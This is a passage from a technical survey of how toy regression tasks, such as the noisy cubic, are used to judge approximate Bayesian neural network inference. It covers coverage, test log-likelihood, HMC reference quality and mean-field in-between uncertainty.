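- The network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, stayed closest to the true curve up to x = 6 but was growing linearly much further out. At x = 200, a GELU network of the same size predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

The training data could hardly have distinguished these networks. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about predictions that continue in straight lines far from the data to regression networks with few inputs and no normalisation, because others have found that networks with many inputs tend towards a constant prediction there. The noisy cubic task is exactly the kind of problem their claim covers, which is a reason for caution about applying its extrapolation results to large networks.

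### Three questions that one plot mixes

Judging a method by a plot of its uncertainty band around the true cubic mixes three questions: whether the method matches the exact posterior of its own model, whether its intervals cover the truth, and whether the prior was sensible.

Whether a method matches its own posterior can be checked against a closed-form answer, or against a long HMC run with the same network, prior and noise, as in the inference experiments on ReLU networks. The true curve is irrelevant to this check. Hernández-Lobato and Adams use "ground truth" to mean the HMC predictions in the original cubic experiment, but their plots also show the cubic, so a reader can easily judge a method against the wrong curve.

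Coverage does depend on the true curve, and, as with the straight line through the origin, measuring it takes many datasets.

These two tests can disagree. Suppose the exact posterior of a ReLU network at x = 6 is centred on 160 with a standard deviation of 20. The true value of 216 is 2.8 standard deviations away, outside the 95% interval. A faulty approximation that doubles the standard deviation to 40 would include it and look better on the plot. Now suppose the true curve followed x³ up to x = 4 and then continued along the tangent, reaching 160 at x = 6. There are no training data beyond x = 4, so the data and both posteriors would be the same, but the narrower band would be the better one.

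Whether a prior is sensible depends on what someone could reasonably have believed about the curve before seeing the points, so comparing bands cannot settle the question. If an engineer knows that a quantity follows a cubic law, an error bar of 12 at x = 6 is reasonable and one of 80 is wider than that knowledge justifies. If the engineer knows only that the curve is smooth, even 80 may be too small. Papers that use the noisy cubic task rarely state what knowledge of the curve their prior is meant to represent, and this is not obvious from a Gaussian prior on the weights.

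Rocha and colleagues argue against requiring more uncertainty wherever data are distant, because what the data determine depends on the set of functions under consideration. They used a curve that follows an exact rule and found that recovering the rule was enough to answer 56.3% of their test questions far from the data. Distance-based uncertainty measures rated those same questions the most uncertain, while ensembles of neural networks gave confident wrong answers. The researchers conclude that only a model that assumes an exact rule can be used to identify reliably which distant answers the data determine. The straight-line model also allows only a small set of functions, but its predictions are confident and wrong. Restricting the set helps only if it contains the true function, which researchers know on a toy task but usually not on real data.

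Whether the exact posterior is even the right target for a large network is a separate dispute.

### A network that can be checked against the formula

Researchers can check inference without relying on HMC if the network itself is a polynomial. Fronk, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian polynomial neural networks and polynomial neural ordinary differential equations*, used such a network on a relative of the noisy cubic task,

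$$f(x) = 1 + x + 2x^2 + 4x^3.$$

Their network multiplies the outputs of linear layers element by element and has no activation functions such as ReLU. Each multiplication can raise the output polynomial's degree by one, so the designer fixes the degree in advance. The version for this task had 180 weights and biases, but its output was always a cubic with four coefficients. To find the posterior for those coefficients, they drew samples of the weights and multiplied out the polynomial for each sample. They compared the result with Bayesian linear regression on $1, x, x^2, x^3$, using the formula for $\Sigma$ and $\mu$ above.

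The dataset had 200 evenly spaced inputs between −1.25 and 1.25 and noise with a variance of 9. The noise's standard deviation of 3 is large, because the curve runs only from about −5 to 13 on that range. Applying the Legendre formula to this design gives exact posterior standard deviations of about 0.32, 0.73, 0.46 and 0.72 for the four coefficients, in order of increasing power. The coefficient of $x$ has a true value of 1, so a standard deviation of 0.73 leaves considerable doubt about it.

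Fronk and colleagues tested the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), the Laplace approximation and mean-field variational inference. NUTS is a form of HMC that sets its path lengths automatically, and they ran it for 1,000 warm-up steps and 1,000 further steps. They repeated the experiment on 100 datasets and counted how often the 90% and 95% intervals contained the true coefficients.

| Method | Posterior width compared with the formula | Coverage over 100 datasets | Cost |
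|---|---|---|---|
| NUTS | Slightly narrower | Least consistent | About 30 minutes |
| Laplace approximation | Slightly wider | Closest to the formula | About 1 minute |
| Mean-field variational inference | Narrowest of all | Slightly better than NUTS | Less than NUTS, but hard to tune |

NUTS had the worst coverage, which is surprising because HMC-type samplers usually serve as the reference. Its intervals on the plotted dataset were wider than those of variational inference, so width alone is unlikely to explain the result. Some of its intervals may have been in the wrong place because the chain had not converged. Fronk and colleagues compared the start and end of a chain and found no significant difference in the average coefficients, and they judged 1,000 samples sufficient after trying 500 and 10,000. But a check on one dataset does not guarantee that the sampler worked on the other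 100. Chance also matters, because with 100 datasets a method whose true coverage is 95% will often score anywhere from 91% to 99%.

The formula also differs slightly from the network's own posterior. The coefficients are sums of products of weights, so a Gaussian prior on the weights does not produce a Gaussian prior on the coefficients. A difference between NUTS and the formula could therefore come from the prior rather than from poor sampling. This probably matters little here, because 200 points constrain four coefficients fairly well. Fronk and colleagues gave each weight a prior standard deviation of 100,000 and found no significant effect when they varied it. An earlier version of the study (Fronk and colleagues, 2023) used a standard deviation of 100 and half as many samples, and the posterior widths came out in the same order. In that version, variational inference was the only method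 whose intervals missed part of the true curve.

They then used polynomial networks to recover differential equations from noisy measurements. On a damped oscillator, whose equations also contain cubic terms, variational inference was again overconfident, with intervals too narrow to contain the true path. NUTS, which had come close to the formula on the cubic, could not predict the path beyond time 2, although the training data ran to time 25. The Laplace approximation gave the most accurate estimates.

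## Can a toy task show whether approximate inference is accurate?

Yao and colleagues compared ten methods with HMC on the same network, prior and noise, using two curves with one input each.

### Ten methods against HMC

| | Cubic task | Wavy task |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0.1x³ | −(1 + x) sin(1.2x) |
| Noise variance | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Training inputs | 80 from [−4, −1] and [1, 4] | 80 from [−6, −2] and [2, 6], plus 2 from [−2, 2] |
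| Validation inputs | 20 from the same ranges | 20 and 2 from the same ranges |
| Test inputs | 200 from [−4, 4] | 200 from [−6, 6] |

The wavy task was designed so that the model suits the data, but on the cubic task the prior allows much more variation than the curve has.

Each weight in the 50-unit network had an N(0, 1) prior, and every method received the true noise variance. Yao and colleagues ran each method from 20 random starts, kept the run with the best log-likelihood on the validation points, and drew 500 samples from its posterior. For HMC, they discarded the first 40,000 of 50,000 iterations and kept every 20th of the rest. The step size began at 0.002. Every 100 iterations, they raised it by 10% if the acceptance rate was above 80% and cut it by 10% if the rate was below 20%.

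Six of the ten methods fit an adjustable distribution to the posterior. Of these, Bayes by Backprop and probabilistic backpropagation (PBP) treat the weights as independent, and black-box α-divergence uses a different measure of fit. The other three, matrix-variate Gaussians, multiplicative normalizing flows and Bayes by Hypernet, can represent dependence between weights. Two more methods are Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble. The last two, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) and stochastic-gradient HMC (SGHMC), are samplers that reduce computation by calculating each step from a small random batch of the data. SGLD adds random noise to ordinary training steps.

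On the cubic, PBP's mean prediction was nearly the same as HMC's, but its uncertainty band hardly widened in the gap. PBP's 95% intervals had an average width of 2.01, barely more than the 1.96 that noise alone accounts for, while HMC's averaged 3.09. Yet PBP had the best test log-likelihood of all the methods, −0.25 against −0.42 for HMC. All seven methods with narrower average intervals than HMC scored higher than HMC, and the three with wider intervals scored lower. SGHMC scored lowest, at −0.53, although Yao and colleagues judged its predictions to be the most similar to HMC's.

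### Why too little uncertainty can score better

Suppose the forecast at some input is a bell curve with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and epistemic variance $v$, and its mean misses the true curve by $m$. The expected log-likelihood of a new noisy outcome is

$$-\tfrac12 \log\bigl(2\pi(\sigma^2 + v)\bigr) - \frac{\sigma^2 + m^2}{2(\sigma^2 + v)}.$$

The first term falls as $v$ grows, because a wider bell curve is lower in the middle. The second term becomes less negative, because a wider forecast is penalised less for the same miss. The score is highest at $v = m^2$, where the epistemic variance equals the squared miss on this particular curve.

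In the cubic task, the training data have a gap between −1 and 1. The curve 0.1x³ stays within 0.1 of zero there, and a straight line across the gap is never off by more than 0.04, so any method that joins the two groups of points smoothly predicts the curve almost exactly. But the 80 training points do not show that the curve is nearly straight in the gap. A posterior that allows for bumps is a reasonable response to the missing data, and it scores worse only because this curve has none.

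The next table applies the formula to two invented forecasts for the gap, with the task's noise variance of 0.25.

| Epistemic standard deviation | Score if the mean misses by 0.1 | Score if the mean misses by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.75 | −2.65 |
| 1 | −1.13 | −1.53 |

The narrow forecast scores 0.39 better than the wide one if the miss is small and 1.12 worse if it is large. The last column is also the average score over many possible curves that vary around the mean with a standard deviation of 1, because the formula depends on the miss only through $m^2$. If the wide posterior correctly describes which curves are plausible, it scores better on average over those curves, but a single-curve benchmark tests only one of them.

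The test outcomes on the cubic seem to have had no noise, which gave narrow forecasts an even larger advantage. Every method had an RMSE between 0.12 and 0.29, well below the noise's standard deviation of 0.5, and covered 100% of the outcomes. With noisy outcomes, even a perfect model would score about −0.73 on average, and PBP's −0.25 would be practically impossible. Without noise, the ceiling is −0.23, the scores in the middle column of the table become −0.26 and −1.03, and the narrow forecast's lead doubles to 0.77.

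Another version of the score rewards narrowness whatever the miss. It takes the log-likelihood of each sampled network separately and averages the results, instead of averaging the networks' densities before taking the logarithm. For Gaussian noise its expected value is

$$-\tfrac12 \log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{\sigma^2 + m^2 + v}{2\sigma^2},$$

which can only fall as $v$ grows. Yao and colleagues print this version in their appendix, but their numbers cannot come from it: on the wavy task, HMC's RMSE would force a score of −8.3 or lower, and they report −1.40. *Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2026) does average the scores of individual networks in its BNN experiment, because no true posterior samples are available for comparison. By that measure, a sampler that returned copies of the single best network would beat one that sampled the posterior correctly.

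An approximation can also get a better test log-likelihood by overstating uncertainty. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) fitted a straight line with constant noise to 100 points whose real noise varied. They then widened a good approximation of the posterior. The widened versions were further from the exact posterior but scored better, because their wider forecasts compensated for the wrong noise model. The exact 95% interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07, but the best-scoring approximation gave −0.29 to 1.99, so someone who chose the approximation by its score would no longer conclude that the slope differs from zero.

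With ten data points, some stretched approximations scored clearly higher than the exact posterior even though the linear model was correct in every respect. Deshpande and colleagues note that this discrepancy should disappear with a correct model and enough data, because the exact posterior's forecasts then approach the process that generated the data. A toy task with 20 points is far from that limit.

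### A curve that suits the model

The ranking looks quite different on the wavy task. The table lists the methods by test log-likelihood, with the spread Yao and colleagues report. Coverage is for 95% intervals.

| Method | RMSE | Test log-likelihood | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGHMC | 1.18 | −1.27 ± 0.26 | 86% | 2.62 |
| HMC | 0.85 | −1.40 ± 0.28 | 86% | 1.79 |
| SGLD | 0.86 | −3.60 ± 0.75 | 75% | 1.37 |
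| Black-box α-divergence | 1.86 | −5.41 ± 2.82 | 78% | 6.57 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.45 | −5.99 ± 1.82 | 60% | 1.64 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.90 | −6.65 ± 0.09 | 84% | 1.50 |
| Bayes by Hypernet | 1.32 | −12.55 ± 8.23 | 65% | 1.21 |
| Multiplicative normalizing flows | 1.11 | −13.85 ± 6.87 | 63% | 0.92 |
| Matrix-variate Gaussian | 1.70 | −26.69 ± 12.18 | 64% | 1.47 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2.33 | −41.12 ± 6.23 | 46% | 1.67 |
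| PBP | 2.92 | −106.78 ± 19.64 | 32% | 0.81 |

PBP drops from first place to last. Its intervals are narrow on both tasks, but here the curve bends where data are scarce, so its predictions are confident and wrong. Yao and colleagues take the better agreement between scores and accuracy as a sign that the metrics work reasonably well when the model fits the problem, though they say the scores are still not definitive.

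SGHMC beat the reference by 0.13, which is less than the reported spread of either score. The two methods had identical coverage, but SGHMC had a higher RMSE and intervals almost 50% wider, so they did not give the same posterior. Black-box α-divergence beat the ensemble on log-likelihood, although its prediction error was twice as large and its intervals were more than four times as wide.

HMC itself covered 86% of the outcomes instead of 95%, but this is not necessarily an error in HMC. Even an exact posterior can miss a fixed curve if the curve is unlikely under the prior or the one dataset drawn happens to be unrepresentative. The middle third of the test range had only two training points. A single stretch of 1.7 units where the curve lay outside HMC's band would account for all the misses.

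Yao and colleagues also investigated why the variational methods did badly. Starting several of them at the average of the HMC samples barely changed the results, so poor starting points are unlikely to be the main cause. On the cubic, individual weights in the HMC samples had nearly Gaussian distributions, but replacing the samples with a joint Gaussian that had the same means and covariances changed the predictions a lot. The weights therefore depend on each other in ways that covariances do not capture, and a method can match every mean and covariance and still predict badly.

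The ensemble's error, coverage and width were all close to HMC's on the wavy task. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* found something similar with much larger networks. Ensembles came about as close to HMC's predictions as SGLD did, and closer than standard variational inference, but their predictions still differed from HMC's.

### How good is the reference?

All these comparisons assume that HMC sampled the posterior accurately. Yao and colleagues checked this with trace plots, which show a weight's sampled values in order, and with autocorrelation, which measures how similar nearby samples in the chain are. These checks can reveal a chain that moves too slowly, but not a region that the chain never visited.

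The most common check across chains is $\hat R$ (R-hat). Run $M$ chains of $N$ samples each from different starting points, and let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $b$ the variance of the chains' means. In its simplest form,

$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{\hat V}{W}}, \qquad \hat V = \Bigl(1 - \frac1N\Bigr) W + \Bigl(1 + \frac1M\Bigr) b.$$

If two long chains each have a variance of 1 and their means are 2 apart, $b$ is 2 and $\hat R$ is 2, which clearly exceeds the usual limit of 1.01. If their means are 0.1 apart, $\hat R$ is about 1.004, which is within the limit.

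But chains can agree with each other and still be wrong. Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, ran four chains on a target made of two well-separated bell curves with equal probability. All four started in the same one and never left it, so they missed half the target. In 30 repetitions the largest $\hat R$ was 1.0023. The smallest effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would be equally informative, was 4,858, where a user might require 200. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between chain $i$'s distribution and the target, and $\bar\delta$ is the average difference over $C$ chains, then

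$$\frac1C \sum_{i=1}^{C} \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2 + \frac1C \sum_{i=1}^{C} \lVert \delta_i - \bar\delta \rVert^2.$$

$\hat R$ responds only to the last term, the disagreement between chains, so it does not detect the error they share. Smola also proved that no finite list of such checks can certify convergence, no matter how many chains are run or for how long.

With neural networks, $\hat R$ for a weight can also be huge when nothing is wrong with the predictions, because two chains in mirror-image copies of the same peak have very different weights but represent the same functions. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports reasonably good mixing for the network's output and weaker results for the weights. Changes that improved the checks on the weights made no appreciable difference to the predictions. These results favour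 checking the output, but Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, warn that output checks can encourage a misleading uniformity among chains. They consider better convergence tests for BNNs an open problem. On a toy task, it helps to calculate $\hat R$ for the function's value at many inputs, including some in gaps between the training points, because chains that all fit those points can still disagree elsewhere.

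Small networks aren't necessarily easy to sample. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) drew up to ten million samples from as many as 10,000 chains. In their smaller networks each chain stayed near one peak of the posterior, while in larger ones the posterior looked smoother and more connected. The test log-likelihood levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, and they take this as a sign that sampling the posterior is feasible in practice. This result is encouraging for prediction but is weaker evidence about the posterior, since a method can score well while its uncertainty in a gap in the data is badly wrong.

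*Challenges in Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues, 2022) likewise shows that a chain that has not converged can give valuable predictions. But an HMC run used as the reference has to meet a higher standard. If it has missed some peaks of the posterior, its uncertainty band will usually be too narrow. An approximation with the same fault will then look accurate, and a better one will seem to overestimate uncertainty. Yao and colleagues say that SGHMC tends to overestimate uncertainty, but that conclusion is only as reliable as their HMC run.

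### Checks that need no reference

To test a sampler with simulation-based calibration, the researcher draws a set of weights from the prior, uses that network to generate a dataset, runs the sampler on the dataset, and records where the true value $f(x)$ ranks among the sampled values. If the sampler is exact, the true value is one more draw from the same posterior, so with 99 independent samples all 100 ranks are equally likely. If the sampler's posterior is too narrow, the true value ranks first or last too often over many repetitions. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of HMC methods, notes that the test can expose a systematic bias even when the chains pass the usual checks. For example, a chain that always misses half the posterior would fail the test if the two halves predict different values.

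Another test uses the order of the data. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether two batches of data, $\mathcal{D}_1$ and $\mathcal{D}_2$, arrive together or one after the other:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}_1, \mathcal{D}_2) \propto p(\mathcal{D}_2 \mid w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D}_1).$$

On the noisy cubic task, one could train on ten points, use the resulting posterior as the prior for the other ten, and compare the result with a single run on all 20. Any difference beyond random variation comes from the inference method, since the model and the data are the same. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) tested variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SGLD and another common method on artificial regression problems and real images. They found that these methods did not update consistently and forgot old data. This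 matters most to people who plan to keep adding data to a trained model. Passing the test would not prove that a method is accurate, because a method that always returned the prior would pass too.

### A design that can answer the question

Yao and colleagues used one dataset per task. The 200 test points might seem to make up for this, but they all test the same fitted posterior, so their results tend to agree, as with the straight line through the origin. For $n$ test points with an average correlation of $\rho$ between one point falling inside its interval and another doing so, the equivalent number of independent tests is

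$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}.$$

With 200 points and a correlation of only 0.1, the test set is equivalent to about 10 independent points. If all 200 points were independent, HMC's 86% on the wavy task would be almost six standard errors below 95%. With ten, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so 86% is unremarkable. Adding more test points would hardly help. Noise in the test outcomes weakens the correlation, so the problem is worst where epistemic uncertainty dominates, which is where these tasks are supposed to be informative.

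The remedy is to measure coverage at each input over many datasets. With $R$ datasets, and an interval from $L_r(x)$ to $U_r(x)$ for the function in dataset $r$, the coverage at $x$ is

$$\hat c(x) = \frac1R \sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}\bigl\{L_r(x) \le f(x) \le U_r(x)\bigr\},$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the interval contains the true value and 0 if it does not. With 100 datasets and a true coverage of 95%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/100}$, or about 2.2 percentage points. That is enough to detect a method whose real coverage is 86%, but not to separate 94% from 95%. Getting the standard error down to 1 point takes 475 datasets.

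Sluijterman and colleagues tried this design on a cubic, (2x − 1)³, with noise of standard deviation 0.2. They generated 100 pairs of training and test sets with 1,000 points each, and compared Monte Carlo dropout with a bootstrap, which trains 50 networks on random resamples of the data. In every simulation, both methods' intervals for new outcomes had close to the intended coverage. The intervals for the function itself were much worse, containing the true value in all 100 simulations at some inputs and hardly ever at others. The noise was large enough that an ordinary test set would not reveal these errors.

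They then made data scarce in the middle of the range. The bootstrap's intervals for the function were wider where data were scarce and narrower where they were plentiful, as they should be, while dropout's showed the opposite pattern. Dropout still looked better on coverage, because its 80% intervals covered 83.1% of test outcomes and the bootstrap's covered 86.8%.

When the true function is a fixed cubic, interval coverage still reflects errors in both the model and the inference, so it should be compared with HMC's coverage on the same datasets. One can also draw a new true function from the model's prior for each dataset. The exact posterior's 95% intervals then contain the true value 95% of the time on average, so if an approximation's coverage falls short by more than chance would explain, that suggests an error in the inference. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement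 with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) likewise matches the reference posterior to the process that generated the data.

Distance to the reference posterior needs its own measurement, because two methods can have equal coverage and very different intervals, as HMC and SGHMC did. For two bell curves with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and standard deviations $s_1, s_2$, the 2-Wasserstein distance, which Deshpande and colleagues use for posteriors over weights, is

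$$\sqrt{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2}.$$

Suppose two posteriors for the function have the same mean in a gap but standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Their distance is 0.9, whatever the true curve is. It makes sense to leave the noise out of this comparison, since it is the same in both models and makes their forecasts look more alike. It also makes sense to report the result for gaps separately. The distance between two independent HMC runs shows how much of any difference is sampling error.

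Random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, affect the data, the starting weights and the posterior samples. If a paper reports its seeds and the results of every run, readers can see which of these causes the variation in results. Keeping only the best of 20 starts hides this variation. On the cubic task of Yao and colleagues, the validation points used to choose a run came from the same two ranges as the training points, so the selection did not penalize runs that were badly overconfident in the gap between those ranges.

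Repeating everything 100 times is feasible at this scale. Fronk and colleagues needed half an hour for one NUTS run, so 100 datasets would take about 50 hours on one machine, though the runs can be done in parallel.

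## Can a toy task expose a fault that also affects real data?

A model trained on two separate groups of inputs should usually be less certain about the curve between the groups than at the data. Mean-field variational inference often fails to show this extra uncertainty. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) noticed the fault on a toy plot, explained it with a short proof and then looked for it in real data.

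Their toy data were noisy points from a sine wave, in two clusters with nothing between. The network had one hidden layer of 50 tanh units, which are smooth and S-shaped, and it received the true noise level, a standard deviation of 0.1. They applied four inference methods to it:

- Mean-field variational inference gave error bars about as wide in the gap as at the data.
- HMC gave narrow error bars at the data and much wider ones in the gap.
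- Full-covariance variational inference, which fits one joint Gaussian to all the weights, also widened in the gap but was slightly too wide at the data.
- The linearised Laplace approximation behaved like HMC.

Because HMC used the same kind of network, the narrow mean-field band must come from the approximation and not from the model.

The linearised Laplace approximation starts from trained weights $\hat w$ and the Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ that the ordinary Laplace approximation fits around them. It then replaces the network with a version that is linear in the weights:

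$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; \hat w) + g(x)^\top (w - \hat w),$$

where $g(x)$ lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The epistemic variance is $g(x)^\top \Sigma\, g(x)$, the same formula as for polynomial regression with $g$ in place of the powers of $x$. Oddly, this extra approximation helps. When Foong, Li and colleagues sampled weights from the same Gaussian and ran the real network, the fit was so poor that the error bars would have filled the figure. The linearised version has its own weakness with ReLU units, where $g$ jumps at every kink and so does the width of the band.

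### Why independent weights keep the band narrow

The proof is easiest for a ReLU network with one hidden layer in which the input weights $u_j$ and $b_j$ are fixed and only the output weights $v_j$ and the constant $c$ are random. If these are independent, their variances simply add:

$$\operatorname{Var} f(x) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \sum_j \operatorname{Var}(v_j)\, \max(0,\, u_j x + b_j)^2.$$

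Each squared term is zero on one side of its kink and half a parabola on the other. Its slope never decreases from left to right, which makes it convex, and a sum of convex functions with non-negative multipliers is convex too. Write $V(x)$ for the variance and take any point between $p$ and $q$, so that $t$ lies between 0 and 1. Then

$$V\bigl((1-t)p + tq\bigr) \;\le\; (1-t)V(p) + tV(q) \;\le\; \max\{V(p), V(q)\}.$$

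If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it cannot exceed 0.1 anywhere between them. This holds for any data, prior or training procedure, so better training cannot remove the limit.

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the problem. Suppose the units are $h_1(x) = \max(0, x + 1)$ and $h_2(x) = \max(0, x)$, the data are at x = −1 and x = 1, and the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ have variances of 1 and 4. The table lists the variance of $v_1 h_1(x) + v_2 h_2(x)$, first with independent weights and then with a covariance of −2.

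| | x = −1 | x = −0.5 | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent weights | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Covariance of −2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

With the covariance, whenever $v_1$ goes up by 1, $v_2$ goes down by 2. This moves the curve by 1 in the middle of the gap, but the two changes cancel at x = 1, so the curve still passes through the data. With independent weights, the changes don't systematically cancel, and the variance at x = 1 is at least four times the variance at x = 0. A standard deviation of 0.1 at the right-hand data point therefore allows at most 0.05 in the middle of the gap.

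In general, correlated weights add the term

$$2 \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{Cov}(v_i, v_j)\, h_i(x)\, h_j(x)$$

to the variance. This term can be negative and need not be convex, so the proof no longer applies.

Foong, Li and colleagues checked the explanation with three ReLU networks on the sine data. The first had independent distributions for all its weights. The second had fixed input weights and independent distributions for its output weights. Both produced a convex variance. The third also had fixed input weights, but it used exact Bayesian linear regression for the output weights, which keeps their covariances. Its variance rose in the gap. This is good evidence that the independence of the output weights causes the problem, since fixing the input weights did not stop the variance from rising.

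Treating the input weights as random causes a related difficulty. Data on either side of a gap barely constrain where the kinks between them fall, and HMC samples place the kinks in many different positions. But moving a kink also moves the curve at the data beyond it, unless other weights change to compensate. Mean-field inference treats the weights as independent, so it can't represent these coordinated changes, and the result is either a poor fit or very little variation. In practice, it tends to switch off hidden units, which reduces the number of weights that must stay almost fixed.

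### What changes with more layers

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, extended the result to random input weights. Their first theorem covers any ReLU network with one hidden layer and an independent Gaussian for every weight. With a single input, it applies to points $p$ and $q$ on opposite sides of zero and to any $r$ that is closer to zero than both:

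$$\operatorname{Var} f(r) \le \operatorname{Var} f(p) + \operatorname{Var} f(q).$$

The limit on the variance between the two clusters is now the sum of the variances at the clusters, instead of the larger of the two. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can be at most 0.14 between them. The theorem holds for every method that uses independent Gaussians over the weights, including probabilistic backpropagation, whose uncertainty band hardly widened in the gap of the 0.1x³ experiment. In a numerical check, a 50-unit network trained to match a target variance directly, without any data to fit, still could not produce the bump in variance between the clusters.

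Their second theorem shows that Monte Carlo dropout has a convex variance in the same kind of network if it never drops the inputs. The short proof above gives nearly the whole argument, because dropout leaves the first layer fixed and switches hidden units off independently.

A convex variance is not always a mistake, since exact Bayesian regression with a straight line also produces one. Foong, Burt and colleagues therefore had to show that the exact posterior of these networks does widen in a gap. They used two clusters of points in a two-dimensional input space, and compared HMC with the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. The two were almost indistinguishable, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout were about as confident between the clusters as at them.

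Their third theorem is more encouraging. It shows that a network with two hidden layers and enough units can match any continuous mean function $g$ and any continuous, non-negative variance function $h$ at the same time, as closely as desired on a closed and bounded region, even with independent weights. In the construction, the second hidden layer has two units with outputs $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the network's output is $w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + b$.

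1. Hold almost all the weights in the earlier layers nearly fixed, so that $a_1$ and $a_2$ are ordinary functions of the input.
2. Shape the first unit so that $a_1(x) = g(x) - \min g$, and set $w_1 \approx 1$ and $b \approx \min g$. This gives the right mean.
3. Shape the second unit so that $a_2(x) = \sqrt{h(x)}$, and give $w_2$ a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This adds nothing to the mean and adds $h(x)$ to the variance.

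To represent in-between uncertainty, $a_2$ could be 0.1 at the clusters and 1 in the gap. A single hidden layer cannot do this because each unit's output is a straight line with one kink. A unit in a second layer can form the bump this requires.

But training may not find such a solution. Foong, Burt and colleagues divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by the approximation's at 300 points along a line through both clusters. Between the clusters, the ratio was often around 10 for mean-field inference and dropout, so their error bars were about a tenth of the proper width. At the clusters, the error bars were somewhat too wide. Adding layers did not help. When the researchers started training from a solution that already had suitable in-between uncertainty, training removed it, so the training objective is at least partly responsible.

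That objective rewards a good fit to the data and subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the approximation and the prior. This divergence is large for nearly fixed weights. With an N(0, 1) prior, holding one weight to a standard deviation of 0.001 lowers the objective by at least 6.4 units of log-likelihood, and the construction above does this to almost every weight in the network. An overconfident solution that leaves more weights close to the prior can therefore score higher.

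### The argument that depth is enough

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, drew a more favourable conclusion about mean-field inference from work done in parallel. They argue that deep networks have less need of correlated weights because multiplying layers together creates correlations anyway. Suppose two paths through a network have overall weights $ac$ and $bc$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent. The shared factor links them:

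$$\operatorname{Cov}(ac,\, bc) = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[b]\operatorname{Var}(c).$$

If $a$ is fixed at 1, $b$ is fixed at −2, and $c$ has a variance of 1, the two products have variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −2, the same values that produced the bump in the two-unit example.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that three layers of independent weights can give every pair of overall weights a non-zero covariance in a network without kinks, and they extended part of this result to networks with kinks. They also proved that a wide enough network with two hidden layers can match any well-behaved predictive distribution at each input, not just its mean and variance. They acknowledge that variational inference might not find the right weights, because the match may need very small weight variances, which the objective penalises.

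Their experiments covered both small and large problems. On a two-dimensional classification task, they drew HMC samples from networks with about 1,000 weights and fitted two Gaussians to one peak of the posterior, one with all the covariances and one with none. Leaving out the covariances made the fit much worse in shallow networks but hardly mattered in deep ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, published results for the two kinds of approximation were also close. One 152-layer network reached 80.0% accuracy with independent weights and 79.1% with some covariances, although its log-likelihood was slightly better with the covariances.

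Farquhar and colleagues don't dispute the one-layer theorems, and they agree that mean-field inference does not do especially well on small regression tasks. In their own gap test, they put 750 points on each side of a gap in a noisy sine wave and trained a mean-field network with three hidden layers of 100 units. Its uncertainty band widened in the gap, though less than HMC's. This was a single run, with the balance between prior and data selected from a wide range of settings, so it shows that a deeper mean-field network can produce in-between uncertainty, but not that it typically does.

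Another objection that matters for real data is that the one-layer theorem guarantees less as the number of inputs grows. It limits the variance inside a box to the sum of the variances at its corners. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, so the variance inside could be 1,024 times the corner average without breaking the limit. This criticism is fair, but it does not show that the fault goes away with more inputs. Foong, Burt and colleagues found similarly narrow uncertainty bands between clusters of points with five inputs.

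Theory has established that a network with one hidden layer and independent weights cannot show much in-between uncertainty, while a network with two hidden layers can. Evidence from small regression networks suggests that ordinary variational training usually doesn't use this extra freedom. It is less clear whether the same is true of large classifiers, because accuracy and log-likelihood on ImageNet cannot show whether a network is uncertain in the right places.

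### The gap test on real measurements

Researchers usually pick test rows from the UCI datasets at random, so most test rows have similar rows in the training data. Foong, Li and colleagues designed a harder test. They sorted each dataset by one of its inputs, held out the middle third of the rows for testing and trained on the outer two thirds. They repeated this for every input, so a dataset with eight inputs has eight "gap splits".

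The effect was large on two of the nine datasets, energy (the heating needs of buildings) and naval (the condition of ship engines). The table gives average test log-likelihoods for networks with one hidden layer of 50 units.

| Method | Energy, random splits | Energy, gap splits | Naval, random splits | Naval, gap splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ReLU | −1.02 | −67.81 | 5.75 | −885.51 |
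| Mean-field, ReLU | −0.75 | −42.43 | 6.04 | −1,961.52 |
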